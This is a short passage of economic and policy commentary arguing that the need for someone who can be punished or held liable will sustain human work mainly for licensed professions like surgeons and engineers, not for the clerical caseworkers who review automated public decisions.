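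The disagreement is about whether being punishable counts as work that a machine could do. Restrepo's result assumes that computers can replace people in everything of economic value. If a court or a claimant insists on someone who can go to prison, software can't meet that demand, however capable it is. But an institution can pay compensation without employing anyone to take the blame. Censure does require a person, but a parliament can censure one agency head for a million decisions as easily as for ten.

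Taking on liability also benefits licensed workers most, and caseworkers have no licence. The claim that liability will sustain human work is therefore more plausible for surgeons and engineers than for the clerical staff who review most automated public decisions. Even a licence doesn't guarantee many jobs, since Cigna's doctors were licensed.
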